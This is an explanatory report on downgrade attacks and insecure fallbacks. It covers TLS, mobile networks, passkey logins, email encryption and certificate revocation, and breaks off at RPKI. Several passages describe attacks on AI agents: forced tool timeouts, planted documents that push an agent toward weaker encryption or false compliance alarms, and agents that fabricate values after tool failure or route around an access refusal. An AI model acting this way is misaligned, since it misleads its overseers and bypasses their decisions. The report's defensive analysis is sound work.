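# Fallback behaviour and downgrade attacks when trusted information channels fail

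## What a fallback is and why an attacker would trigger one

A fallback is the source, method or mode that a system switches to when its preferred one fails. For example, a phone that loses its 5G signal may connect over an older network, and a navigator whose satellite receiver fails may go back to using compass and speed. Without a fallback, a system would often stop working, so official guidance recommends having one. Open Security Architecture's *CP-13 Alternative Security Mechanisms* reproduces a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's security catalogue that calls for organisations to keep alternative mechanisms ready for when the primary one is unavailable or compromised. According to the accompanying guidance, these alternatives "may be less effective".

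If the fallback is weaker than the preferred mechanism, an attacker who cannot defeat the preferred mechanism has a reason to disable it. A downgrade attack makes a system use a weaker method or source than it could, so that the attacker can exploit the weaker one. The term comes from network protocols, where two computers first negotiate how to protect their connection. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a manual for people who write internet standards, define a downgrade attack as tampering with that negotiation so that the parties settle on weaker protection than they otherwise would. Alashwali and Rasmussen (2018), in *What's in a Downgrade?*, analysed fifteen such attacks on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and found that attackers modified messages, injected new ones, or dropped them. Dropping matters most here because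 it requires no forgery. Some web browsers responded to a failed connection by retrying with an older version of the protocol, so an attacker could cause a downgrade just by deleting the first message.

The US non-profit MITRE lists the general weakness as *CWE-757* in its public catalogue of software and hardware flaws. The entry covers protocols that let the parties negotiate an algorithm but do not select the strongest one available to both. According to the entry, the victim may not notice the switch, and some downgrades happen without anyone interfering with the network. This definition is too narrow for a satellite receiver or an AI system, which usually chooses among sources of information rather than algorithms. The word "downgrade" has been spreading to those cases. For example, *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) uses "protocol downgrade" for attacks on the messages that AI systems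 send each other.

### What a signature cannot do

In this report, a channel is any route by which a system receives information, such as a network connection, a radio signal, a sensor or a database lookup. A channel is trusted if the system can check its origin and integrity, or has good reason to rely on them. Integrity means that the data received are the data the sender sent. Authenticity, as used here, also requires that the sender is who the receiver thinks it is. Availability is a separate property and means only that the information arrives when the system needs it.

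The same distinction applies to attacks. Spoofing attacks authenticity by sending a false signal or message that passes for a genuine one. Denial attacks availability by any means, such as overloading a server, deleting messages in transit, or jamming (drowning a radio signal in noise). *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes a denial attack on AI systems that look up documents before answering, in which a single planted "blocker" document makes answers less available without promoting any particular false answer.

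Encryption and signatures are good at stopping spoofing but do very little to prevent denial of service. For example, the security extensions for the domain name system, the internet's directory for turning names into addresses, attach digital signatures to the directory's records, so software with the right key can reject a forged record. But Arends (2005), in *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements*, states that the extensions give no protection against denial of service. When a record is missing, the software has nothing to check. Arends adds that software that has to rely on an unsigned part of the directory needs a "local policy" on whether to accept answers it cannot verify, which is a decision about fallback that signatures do not settle.

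Denial attacks are also easier than forgery. Forging a valid signature requires stealing a key or breaking the signature scheme mathematically. Rescorla and Korver call denial attacks often very easy to mount and difficult to stop, and the standard assumption in their field is that an attacker can remove packets from the network undetectably.

The attacker first blocks the trusted channel, then supplies false information through the weaker fallback. Suppose an attacker can pass a false record through the trusted channel with probability *s*, block that channel long enough to trigger the fallback with probability *d*, and then pass a false record through the fallback with probability *w*. The two-step attack succeeds with probability *d* × *w*, so strengthening the trusted channel's signature lowers *s* but does not make this attack less likely to succeed. With invented figures of one in a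 million for *s*, one in two for *d* and one in five for *w*, the two-step attack works one time in ten, 100,000 times as often as an attack on the signature. As *d* approaches 1, the system becomes only as secure as its fallback.

In this sense, a system is only as trustworthy as the weakest source an attacker can force it to use, provided it acts on that source as freely as it would on a stronger one. If the system does less when its information is worse, an attacker gains less by forcing the fallback.

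### Failing open and failing closed

When a security check breaks down, a system can either continue without it (failing open) or refuse to continue (failing closed). According to MITRE's *CWE-636*, designers let products fail open because they want them to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down. Its example is a network switch, which uses a table of addresses to deliver each message only to the intended machine. An eavesdropper can overflow the table with a flood of spoofed addresses, and some switches then send every message to every machine, including the eavesdropper's.

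Alashwali and Rasmussen describe a similar fallback in email, where servers that can encrypt their connections continue in plain text if the upgrade to encryption fails for any reason. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026) records the same flaw in an AI agent product, OpenClaw, whose users could install an untrusted plugin after its security scan had failed. Cybersecurity Help rated the risk as low and knew of no public exploit. Failing closed avoids all of these problems but stops the service, which may be what an attacker wants.

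### An agent, a registry and an invoice

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool call is a request from the agent to outside software, such as a search engine or a database, together with the result it gets back. Browsers and mail servers use fallbacks that a programmer wrote in advance and that anyone can find by reading the code, but an agent often makes up its fallback on the spot. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, list what agents do after a tool fails: try again, pick another tool, switch to another set of stored instructions, or build a new plan.

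The rest of the report uses one example. A company's accounts agent receives an invoice by email from a regular supplier. Before paying, the agent must check the supplier's bank details in an internal registry, which is the trusted channel. The agent sends its request, but it times out.

The agent now has four options. It can wait, which lets in no false information but may make the payment late. It can use a stored copy of the registry entry from last month, which came from a good source, but the supplier may have changed banks since. Continuing for a limited time on data stored before an outage, or predicted from such data, is called holdover. It can search the web for the supplier's bank details, and so rely on whoever published a page that ranks well. Or it can accept the details in the invoice email, which skips the check altogether, because the registry was there to test those details.

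Now suppose the invoice is a fake showing the attacker's account number. The attacker cannot alter the registry, but may be able to make it time out. Ma and colleagues describe a plausible way to disrupt a different service, a file scanner. An attacker who controls another application under the same request quota uses up the allowance, and the agent's own requests start to fail. The same method would work on a registry with a shared quota.

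This attack relies mainly on an outage and a plausible piece of data. Prompt injection can help, but the attacker doesn't need it. Prompt injection is text planted in material an AI agent reads so that the agent will obey it as an instruction ("ignore your rules and pay this account"). The fake invoice only has to contain an account number, as every invoice does, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none.

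### The five stages

Every fallback has five stages, and an attacker can exploit each of them. The system detects a failure, decides how to respond, switches to a weaker source, operates on it, and eventually returns to the preferred one.

At the detection stage, the attacker can create the appearance of a failure, as with the exhausted quota, or conceal a real one. Concealment may be the better choice against AI agents. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that a model reported a failure accurately when the tool signalled it, but asserted values when the tool reported success and returned nothing usable. If the registry returns "success" with a corrupted account field, the agent may never start its fallback procedure, however careful that procedure is.

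The system then decides what to do, and the attacker tries to influence that decision. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) reports a test in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had to configure encryption for a group of servers. One document it retrieved contained a compatibility note that claimed a newer, stronger key exchange caused connection failures with older clients, and recommended a classical setting until the problem was patched. The agent chose the weaker setting in 40 of 40 runs. Nothing had failed, but a believable report of failure was enough to cause a downgrade without any interference on the network.

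An attacker can also create doubt to make an agent stop, so telling agents to stop when in doubt is not a complete defence. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false compliance warnings in documents that agents read during legitimate work. The warning derailed Gemini 3 Flash in 9.8% of 51 task pairs with an ordinary prompt, and in 86.3% with a prompt that put caution first.

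Switching to a fallback can remove protections that the original route provided. A registry lookup supplies a supplier's account number, and may also confirm that the company has approved the supplier and has not frozen its payments. A web search returns only the number, so the other checks are lost without anyone deciding to drop them, unless the new route also enforces them. Fallbacks can also be chained, which gives an attacker several switches to force. *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN* (2026) describes a computer that sends data about a suspicious program to a main server, falls back to an older server if the main one misses its deadline, and finally runs a reduced scan of its own that may miss malware the servers would catch. An attacker who can block both servers can force the computer to rely on that reduced scan.

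While the system runs on the fallback, the attacker delivers the false information and tries to prolong the outage for as long as it is useful. Meanwhile, stored data get older, and there is no strong source to contradict the weak one. For some actions, a later correction comes too late. For example, the agent can send a bank transfer within a minute, and the money may be gone before the registry is back.

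The return from a fallback gets less attention than it deserves. If the agent saved the account number from the fake invoice as the supplier's new details, the next payment will also go to the attacker, even though every channel is working again. An attacker can also force a system to switch back and forth. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes "authority-denial" attacks, where an adversary keeps producing apparently bad evidence about an agent, so that the agent repeatedly loses its permissions and its pending actions become void. One remedy the paper describes is hysteresis, which sets different thresholds for switching away and switching back so that the system doesn't keep alternating between states. But hysteresis must not delay a protective response that the rules require after a confirmed integrity failure.

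### Accident, attack or refusal

A system often cannot tell why a channel has failed. The malware scanner's request may time out because the server is overloaded, under maintenance or under attack, and the timeout looks the same in each case. The domain name system has a similar problem. Under the specification that Arends describes, when a record fails its signature check, the checking server reports "Server Failure" to simpler software downstream. There is no standard format for the reason, so that software cannot distinguish a tampered record from a broken machine.

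Besides accident and attack, a third possible cause is that someone refused access on purpose. On the web, a refusal has its own status code, 403. MDN's *403 Forbidden* explains that the server understood the request but refused to process it, so repeating it unchanged will not help. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents mostly failed honestly after explicit permission errors, since nobody can mistake such an error for data. However, MDN also notes that a server's owner may send 404, the code for "not found", to avoid revealing that a resource exists. An agent that receives a 404 may then look for the resource elsewhere, unaware that access was refused.

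The right response depends on the cause. After an accident, a retry or a modest fallback is usually fine. During an attack, the attacker wants the system to use the fallback. After a refusal, any other route to the same result bypasses somebody's decision. Ma and colleagues say that if an agent's authority has been withdrawn, stopping is correct and does not count as failing the task. In the payment example, the finance department might have blocked the supplier's entry because it suspected fraud. If the agent treats the block as an outage, finds the bank details on the web and pays, it makes the payment that the block was meant to prevent.

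If most registry outages are accidents, an agent or its designer will see many harmless fallbacks and wrongly conclude that falling back is safe. An attacker can time an outage so that the fallback helps the attack. The accounts agent cannot see why the registry timed out, but it can see that the timeout came just as an invoice arrived with a bank account the company has never paid before, which is evidence of a possible attack.

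## Retrying with an older method in web encryption, phones and logins

Web browsers used to treat a failed connection as a sign that the server was old. A secure connection begins with a handshake, an exchange of messages in which the browser and server agree on a version of TLS and a set of algorithms, the server proves its identity, and the two sides create encryption keys. The browser offers the newest version it supports, and a correctly written server replies with the newest version they both support. But some servers broke off the connection when offered a version they did not recognise. According to Google's *This POODLE bites* (2014), nearly all browsers worked around such bugs by retrying with older versions, down to SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS that was then almost 18 years old.

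*This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014), the technical advisory behind that announcement, calls this practice the "downgrade dance". The browser chooses a lower version only because the last attempt failed, whereas in ordinary negotiation the server chooses the lower version and names it in its reply.

Suppose a browser and a server both support TLS 1.2, and an attacker controls the network between them. The browser offers TLS 1.2, and the attacker drops the message. The browser retries with TLS 1.1 and then TLS 1.0, and the attacker drops those messages too. When the browser offers SSL 3.0, the attacker lets the message through, and the two sides complete a valid SSL 3.0 handshake. The attacker has forged nothing, and the exchange looks like a connection to an old server or, from the server's side, a connection from an old browser.

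### How POODLE exploited SSL 3.0

The downgrade alone reveals no data, so the attacker also needs a flaw in SSL 3.0. POODLE, which Möller and colleagues published, exploits the way the protocol handles padding. SSL 3.0 can encrypt data in blocks, typically of 16 bytes. It fills the rest of the last block with padding, and the final byte gives the number of padding bytes before it. The protocol also attaches a code that reveals tampering, but the code does not cover the padding. If the whole last block of 16 bytes is padding, the server checks only the final byte, which must equal 15.

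The attacker replaces the padding block with a copy of an earlier encrypted block that contains part of a login cookie, the piece of data by which a website recognises a signed-in user. The server decrypts the copy to what is effectively noise, and usually rejects the message. About once in 256 attempts, the final byte happens to be 15 and the server accepts it. The attacker can then calculate the last byte of the copied block:

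cookie byte = 15 ⊕ *x* ⊕ *y*

Here ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or, *x* is the last byte of the encrypted block just before the padding, and *y* is the last byte of the encrypted block that originally preceded the copied block. Both *x* and *y* are visible on the network. The attacker recovers the rest of the cookie by shifting it one position at a time, which takes an average of 256 requests per byte, or about 4,100 for a 16-character cookie. The attacker also needs a script running in the victim's browser to generate those requests.

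SSL 3.0 had one other type of encryption, RC4, which leaks information when the same secret is sent over many connections. Möller and colleagues therefore concluded that SSL 3.0 could no longer be used securely. Turning off SSL 3.0 in either the browser or the server stops POODLE completely, but some old systems still needed the protocol in 2014.

### Logjam altered the negotiation itself

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes Logjam, an attack that researchers disclosed in 2015 and that worked without a failed connection. It targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret over a public network. The server chooses a prime number *p* and a base *g*. The two sides pick private numbers *a* and *b*, send each other *g*<sup>*a*</sup> mod *p* and *g*<sup>*b*</sup> mod *p*, and both compute the shared secret *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> mod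 *p*. The most efficient known way for an eavesdropper to find the secret is to recover *a* or *b*, which is very hard if *p* is large.

US export rules in the 1990s limited *p* to 512 bits in software sold abroad. The rules lapsed, but many servers kept the "export-grade" option. In March 2015, Adrian and colleagues scanned 539,000 secure sites among the million most popular domains and found that 8.4% still supported it. Modern browsers never requested it, so the attacker changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade key exchange, then changed the server's reply to make it look as if the server had chosen ordinary key exchange.

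The server's signature did not expose this change because it covered the prime and the server's public value, but not the name of the selected method. Messages in the two methods also had the same format, so the browser used the 512-bit prime, which had a valid signature.

TLS had another check that should have caught the rewriting. At the end of the handshake, each side sends a "Finished" message with a code computed over every handshake message as that side saw it. However, the key for this code comes from the shared secret, so the check was only as strong as the key exchange method the two sides had negotiated. An attacker who can break the weak key exchange before the handshake ends can also forge the code.

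The researchers could break the exchange that quickly because most of the computation depends only on the prime, and sites shared primes. Of the vulnerable sites, 82% used a single prime built into many versions of the Apache web server, and 92.3% used either that prime or one other. The preparatory computation took about a week for each of the two primes, with 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores in use for part of that time. The researchers could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds, with a range of 34 to 206. With hardware and software from 2017, the preparation would have taken about two days.

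Many browsers will not wait seventy seconds for a handshake, but the researchers found ways to keep some connections open. Some servers also reused a private number, so an attacker could work it out from one connection and use it on later ones. In all, the researchers could compromise connections to more than 7% of the secure sites in the top million. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes.

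The two attacks call for different defences. In Logjam, the browser and server had different records of the negotiation, so comparing the records would have revealed the attack, provided the attacker couldn't forge the check. In POODLE, the records matched because both sides had taken part in the same SSL 3.0 handshake, which contained no information about the earlier failed attempts.

### Sorting TLS downgrades

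Alashwali and Rasmussen classify their fifteen attacks by what the attacker downgrades, what kind of flaw allows it, how the attacker interferes, and how much damage results. The target can be the protocol version, as in POODLE, or an algorithm, as in Logjam. It can also be the whole encryption layer, as when an attacker strips optional encryption from email.

The kind of flaw determines who has to fix it. Logjam exploited the design of TLS, so even software that followed the specification was vulnerable. FREAK, a similar attack on another type of key exchange, also needed a bug that made browsers accept weak keys they had not requested. Alashwali and Rasmussen identify key sharing as the main flaw behind the DROWN attack. A server with a strong key was at risk if an obsolete server used the same key.

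Thirteen of the fifteen attacks broke a basic guarantee such as secrecy, and the other two weakened the connection without breaking it. Some of the fifteen were theoretical, and the classification assumes the worst case for those, so the count probably overstates the practical damage. But a downgrade to a "less preferred" method can become serious later if someone breaks that method.

### Making a retry identify itself

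POODLE worked because the browser and the server each supported a better protocol than SSL 3.0, but neither knew that the other did. Moeller, who also co-wrote the POODLE advisory, and Langley solved this with a flag called TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, described in *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (2015).

When a browser retries at a version below the highest it supports, it adds the flag to its list of supported algorithms. The flag does not stand for any real algorithm, so a server can never select it, and the old servers the retry is meant for continue the handshake as usual. An updated server compares the offered version with the highest it supports, and if its own is higher, it refuses the connection with an "inappropriate fallback" alert.

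An attacker could try deleting the flag in transit, but that changes the handshake record, and the Finished check detects the change unless the attacker can forge the check.

The flag works only if both sides have the update, and Moeller and Langley recommend sending it but do not require it. They accept leaving it out during the rollout of a new version, when falling back smoothly to the previous version may be better than having no connection. The flag also cannot protect the first round of data in browsers that used False Start, a speed feature that sends this data before the server's Finished message arrives.

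The flag also cannot establish why the first attempt failed. The alert shows that the retry was unnecessary, but a network glitch produces the same alert as an attack. Moeller and Langley tell clients that retry to work around glitches to return to their highest version after receiving the alert. If a client has stored a lower version as the highest the server supports, it must also delete that entry. Otherwise, one bad connection could keep it on the older version long after the network had recovered.

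The flag can also cause outages. If a company has updated only some of the machines that run its website, a browser may fail to connect to an old machine, retry with the flag, reach a new machine, and be refused. The advice is to update the software on every machine before enabling the new protocol version on any of them.

*Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) later removed most of the need for the flag by forbidding both versions and any fallback to them. This left only one possible version downgrade, from TLS 1.3 to TLS 1.2, and TLS 1.3 has its own protection against it. Moriarty and Farrell acknowledged that systems without TLS 1.2 would no longer be able to connect.

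### The marker and the transcript in TLS 1.3

In TLS 1.3, the server gives the warning. Every server sends a 32-byte random value early in the handshake. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* requires a server that supports TLS 1.3 but is about to use TLS 1.2 to overwrite the last eight bytes with a fixed sequence, the first seven of which spell "DOWNGRD" in ASCII. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 must abandon the connection if it finds this marker.

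The server sets the marker whenever it uses the older version, so the browser can detect both an attacker who edits its offer and one who drops messages until it retries with TLS 1.2. A server that is too old to support the marker does not set it, and the connection goes ahead.

The attacker cannot erase the marker from most TLS 1.2 connections because the server signs the random value that contains it. Static RSA, an older type of key exchange, has no such signature, so the marker gives no protection there. Rescorla describes the protection as "limited". The protection also depends on the server setting the marker correctly. A bug report in Mozilla's public tracker describes an automated test in which a server failed to set it for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1.

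In TLS 1.3, the server signs the entire handshake up to that point, including the browser's offer and the server's choice, which closes the gap that Logjam used. If anyone has edited the offer, the signature does not match what the browser sent. The server signs with its long-term key, so breaking the key exchange does not help an attacker forge the signature.

TLS 1.3 lets a server ask the browser to repeat its opening message with different key-exchange settings. In an early draft of the protocol, the record of the handshake restarted after such a request. Alashwali and Rasmussen describe how an attacker could inject a fake request and push the two sides onto a less preferred setting without leaving a trace in the record. Later drafts continued the record across the repeated message.

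The record still covers only one connection. If an attacker stops the first connection from completing and the browser opens a second with a shorter list of options, the signature on the second connection is valid. Rescorla notes that some buggy servers may need multiple attempts, but says retrying this way is vulnerable to downgrade attacks and marks it "NOT RECOMMENDED".

The standard does allow one narrow retry. A returning browser can save time by sending data with its first message. If the server has since gone back to TLS 1.2, the connection fails. The browser may then try again without the early data, but it should keep TLS 1.3 switched on. An attacker who forces this retry therefore slows the connection but doesn't make it less secure.

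### What downgrade resilience means

Cryptographers usually prove a protocol secure in one configuration at a time. In *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols*, Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues (2016) point out that real deployments support many versions and algorithms at once. A proof about the strongest configuration is of little use if an attacker can choose a weaker one.

*Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* calls a protocol downgrade-resilient if, whatever an attacker does, every completed handshake uses the mode that the browser and server would have agreed on, given their settings, without an attacker. Rescorla adopts the same idea as a goal for TLS 1.3, which requires both sides to end up with matching parameters, and with the ones they would have had without an attack.

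A resilient protocol can still use a broken algorithm. If both sides support only that algorithm, then *N*(*A*, *B*) is that algorithm, and using it is not a downgrade. Resilience also does not guarantee a connection. The definition covers only handshakes that complete, so an attacker who drops every message denies service without causing a downgrade.

Retries make it harder to say what *A* is. A retry that offers only TLS 1.2 and gets TLS 1.2 satisfies the definition if *A* means the settings used in that attempt, but violates it if *A* means everything the browser supports. The second reading is the useful one for security, because the user cares whether the data is protected, not which attempt carried it. A protocol can satisfy the definition on the first reading even when the browser that uses it violates the definition on the second.

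### From post-quantum back to classical keys

A large enough quantum computer could break Diffie-Hellman and the signatures that most websites use today. Browsers and servers have therefore begun to add post-quantum key exchange, which quantum computers are not known to break, usually alongside a classical method. Many servers still support only classical key exchange, so browsers must accept it too, which creates a new opportunity for downgrades.

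An attacker may want such a downgrade before any quantum computer exists, to record traffic now and decrypt it later. TLS 1.3 protects well against this. If the attacker removes the post-quantum option from the browser's offer, the server's signature no longer matches, and nobody can forge that signature yet. But post-quantum keys make the opening message larger, and some servers and network equipment have failed to handle it. If a browser retries with only classical keys after such a failure, an attacker can drop the larger message to force a downgrade, as in POODLE.

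An attacker with a quantum computer could also forge the server's classical signature, pose as the server, and claim to support nothing newer. The browser cannot detect this from the handshake, because everything it could check there comes from the attacker. It needs to know in advance that the real server supports a newer kind of signature.

*PQC Continuity*, an internet draft from 2025, proposes that a server promise to present a post-quantum certificate for a stated period and that the browser store this promise. If the server later appears to offer only a classical certificate, the browser refuses to connect. This does not protect a first visit, when the browser has no stored promise. A site that has to withdraw its post-quantum certificate before the period ends will also lock out returning visitors.

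Engineers have proposed a different fix for IKEv2, a protocol that sets up many virtual private networks. In the original design, each side signs its own opening message but not the other's. With the extension, both sides authenticate the whole opening exchange, as in TLS 1.3. This helps when an attacker has stolen one side's signing key and can break the weaker key exchange, but not when the attacker can forge both sides' signatures.

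### Phones that accept an unsigned refusal

In POODLE, the attacker had to make the strong method fail, but an attacker on a mobile network may only need to claim that the strong method is unavailable. A network sometimes has to turn a phone away before the two have set up any shared keys, for example because the phone has no valid subscription. Mobile standards therefore allow phones to act on certain reject messages without checking who sent them.

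In *Practical Attacks Against Privacy and Availability in 4G/LTE Mobile Communication Systems* (2016), Shaik, Borgaonkar and colleagues sent such messages to 4G phones from a fake base station, a radio transmitter that poses as part of the operator's network. The phones then treated 4G as unavailable and looked for 3G or 2G instead. Falling back to 2G matters most because a 2G network checks the phone's identity but the phone does not check the network's. A fake 2G station can therefore pose as the operator and make the phone use weak encryption or none.

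Luo, Garbelini and colleagues (2025) showed in *SNI5GECT* that an attacker can push a phone from 5G to 4G without running a fake base station. Their system listens to the unprotected messages that a phone and a genuine base station exchange at the start of a connection, and injects its own messages at the right moment. The researchers reported success rates of 70% to 90% at distances of up to 20 metres. The attack works only until the phone and the network switch on their security protections, so the attacker has to be nearby while the phone is connecting.

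A drop to 4G is much less serious than a drop to 2G, because phones do authenticate the network on 4G. But it still exposes the phone to known 4G weaknesses, including ways of tracking its location.

Users can remove the worst option, 2G, themselves. Android has let owners of supported phones switch it off since version 12, except for emergency calls, and Apple's Lockdown Mode for iPhones also disables it. As with SSL 3.0, disabling the old technology causes problems for people who still depend on it, in this case those in areas with only 2G coverage. The setting does not prevent a downgrade from 5G to 4G, and few people could manage with 4G switched off.

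### Logins that offer something weaker than a passkey

A passkey replaces a password with a cryptographic key stored on the user's device. The browser will use it only on the genuine website, so a phishing page at a lookalike address gets nothing, even if it fools the user. But most login services also offer other methods, such as a code sent by text message, for people whose device or browser does not support passkeys.

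In August 2025, researchers at the security company Proofpoint demonstrated how an attacker could exploit the fallback to weaker login methods in Microsoft's login service. Their phishing page relayed messages between the victim and the real service, but misreported the victim's browser as one without passkey support. The service then offered weaker methods. When the victim approved the login with one of them, the attacker captured the session cookie, which gives access to the account without another login. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use the technique at that time, and suggested this was because the many accounts without a passkey were easier targets.

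Nobody asked the victim's device to use the passkey, so the passkey's cryptography played no part in this attack. The login service relied on the browser's description of itself, which anyone between the browser and the service can change. The service had better information in its own records, which showed that the account had a passkey.

An organisation can require a passkey for an account, so that the service refuses a login from a device that reports no passkey support instead of sending a code by text message. But people lose their phones, and the service needs a way to let them back in. If a call to the help desk is enough to register a new device, an attacker can call and claim to have lost the old one.

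## When missing proof is treated as normal

The downgrades described so far push a system onto an older method of protection. Sometimes a system carries on with no protection when a security check returns nothing, so an attacker doesn't need to force it onto an older method.

A check on a claim can confirm it, contradict it, or produce no answer. Many systems respond to no answer as they would to confirmation. The accounts agent pays an invoice when the registry shows a match and stops when it shows a mismatch. If the agent also pays when the registry times out, an attacker can get a fake invoice paid by keeping the check from finishing.

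The attacker has no weaker source to fool, so *w* in the first section's *d* × *w* is 1, and the attack works whenever the attacker can block the answer.

Designers accept missing proof because it usually has an innocent cause. The proof may never have existed, as when a website doesn't offer encryption, or it may have failed to arrive. The receiver usually can't tell which. Most of the repairs below let the receiver know in advance that proof should exist.

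### Deleting the offer of encryption

People who type a web address usually leave out the "https://". A browser may then request the page over an unencrypted connection, and the website redirects it to the encrypted version. In 2009 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike demonstrated sslstrip, a tool that intercepts this redirect. The attacker opens an encrypted connection to the website and passes the pages to the browser in plain text, with every secure link rewritten as an insecure one. The browser never receives a certificate, so it shows no certificate warning and treats the site as one that doesn't use encryption.

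Email has the same problem. Two mail servers first connect in plain text, and the receiving server lists the features it supports. If the list includes STARTTLS, the sending server can switch to encryption. If an attacker on the network deletes that entry, the sender typically delivers the message in plain text, as it would to an old server that doesn't support encryption.

*Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, a 2015 study by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, measured how often this happened, using the server settings of a million popular domains and more than a year of connections to and from Gmail. The largest providers encrypted their mail, but good practice was not yet widespread among more than 700,000 other servers. In the worst case reported, 96% of messages from Tunisia to Gmail were downgraded to plain text. Vice's *Email Encryption Is Broken* quotes the researchers as finding that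 more than 20% of mail in seven countries was in plain text. The networks they listed included several airports and airlines.

These figures are old and don't measure how much of the stripping was hostile. The researchers accepted that some networks may do it for legitimate filtering, such as scanning mail for malicious content. Even then, the message crosses the public internet in plain text, where anyone on the route can read it.

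The usual fix on the web is for the browser to remember that a site requires encryption. Under HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a website uses an encrypted connection to instruct the browser to accept only encrypted connections for a set period, often a year. If an attacker later strips the encryption, the browser blocks the page and does not let the user continue. Like the stored promise of a post-quantum certificate, this policy can't protect the browser's first connection to a site, because the browser has not yet received it. Browser makers partly solve this by shipping a list of sites that always require encryption, but it protects only the sites on the list.

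Some browsers now try the encrypted version of a site first, even without a stored policy. If they return to plain text when that attempt fails, an attacker can force them to do so by dropping packets.

Engineers were already discussing an email counterpart to HSTS when Durumeric presented the findings at a standards meeting. That counterpart, MTA-STS, became a standard in 2018. A domain publishes a policy that lists its mail servers and requires encryption. It hosts the policy on a secure web server and announces it in the domain name system. Sending servers fetch the policy and store it. But a sender that has no stored policy and cannot fetch one must deliver the message as if no policy existed. An attacker who is present at first contact can therefore block the policy and then delete the STARTTLS offer.

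An alternative called DANE works on first contact. The domain owner publishes a signed record in the domain name system that identifies the key or certificate its mail server will present. A sender that finds this record requires encryption. Deleting the record doesn't help an attacker, because the system's security extensions also provide signed statements that a record does not exist. If the sender gets neither the record nor a signed statement that it doesn't exist, it holds the message and tries again later.

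DANE depends on another channel being secure. The recipient's domain must sign its records, the sender must check the signatures, and both depend on the keys of the domains above the recipient's in the hierarchy. DANE offers no protection for the many domains that have never signed their records. An attacker can still stop the mail by blocking the lookup, but email tolerates this better than most services because a mail server can queue a message for days.

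### The revocation server that does not reply

A website's certificate is a signed statement that links the site's name to a public key. The certificate authority that signs it can revoke it before it expires, for example after someone steals the matching private key. For years, browsers checked for revocation by querying the authority's server during the visit, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

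Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*, which describes the browser before a later redesign, calls failing closed "hard fail" and failing open "soft fail". Firefox soft-failed by default, loading the page even if no valid reply came within two seconds, or ten for certificates with extended identity checks.

Mozilla points out that a stolen key is useless unless the thief also has some control over the victim's network connection. A thief who runs the victim's Wi-Fi hotspot has that control and can block the OCSP query. So the check tends not to happen in the situation it was meant for.

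Firefox was much stricter when the server did reply. Even under soft fail, it showed an error page if the server returned a status of "unknown" or a request to try again later. An attacker would therefore make sure that no reply arrived.

Browser makers had practical reasons for soft fail. OCSP requests often failed, for example when the login page of a public Wi-Fi network blocked them, and a site could stall for up to 15 seconds while the browser waited. With hard fail, a fault at one certificate authority could have made every site that used it unreachable.

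One fix combined "stapling", in which the website fetches a recent OCSP reply and attaches it to the handshake, with a "must-staple" flag in the certificate. The flag makes the browser refuse the connection if the reply is missing, and an attacker cannot delete the flag without invalidating the authority's signature. But a website that fails to fetch a fresh reply locks out its visitors, and few sites took the risk. Let's Encrypt described the affected must-staple users as a "very small percentage" of subscribers in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (2024), which announced the end of its OCSP service.

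Short-lived certificates avoid the query. Firefox skips revocation checks on certificates valid for less than ten days, because they expire about as soon as an old OCSP reply would. An attacker cannot suppress an expiry date, though a stolen key remains useful until then.

The most complete fix is to send revocation data to the browser before it needs to check a certificate. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a system that downloads a compressed set of all revoked certificates recorded in public certificate logs, updates it every 12 hours, and checks it on the user's computer. Desktop Firefox has used it since version 137. CRLite downloads an average of 300 kB a day, whereas the certificate authorities' full revocation lists total about 300 MB. Because looking up a certificate requires no network connection, an attacker who controls the network during the visit cannot block the check.

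Mozilla says that the hand-picked lists Chrome downloads contain about 1% of revocations, or 35,000 out of four million. The figure comes from a post promoting Mozilla's own product, but the gap is large. A short list recreates the problem of a missing answer, because a revoked certificate that isn't on the list looks the same as a good one.

CRLite is a form of holdover, so its stored revocation data can be out of date. The data can be up to 12 hours old even when nobody interferes, and an attacker who blocks updates can keep a recent revocation out of it. To do this, the attacker must control the victim's connection from before the revocation until the attack, which is much harder than dropping one query.

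Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the first reason, because each query revealed to the authority which site a person at a given address was visiting. The other reason was simplicity, as the service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Suppressed replies were not a stated reason. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, wrote more bluntly that OCSP was "not making anyone more secure".

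The changeover also seems to have left Firefox without revocation information even when no attacker was involved. A user reported in Mozilla's bug tracker that current versions of Firefox accepted revoked Let's Encrypt certificates. New certificates no longer came with an OCSP service to query, and the user had expected CRLite to be enforced by then.

### How Stalloris turned invalid routes into unknown ones

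The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks that tell each other which addresses they can reach. The protocol they use, BGP, lets any network announce a route to any block of addresses, including one that belongs to somebody else. An attacker can use a false announcement to draw traffic to itself, which is called a hijack. To prevent this, owners of address blocks publish signed records, in a system called RPKI, that name the network allowed to announce each block.

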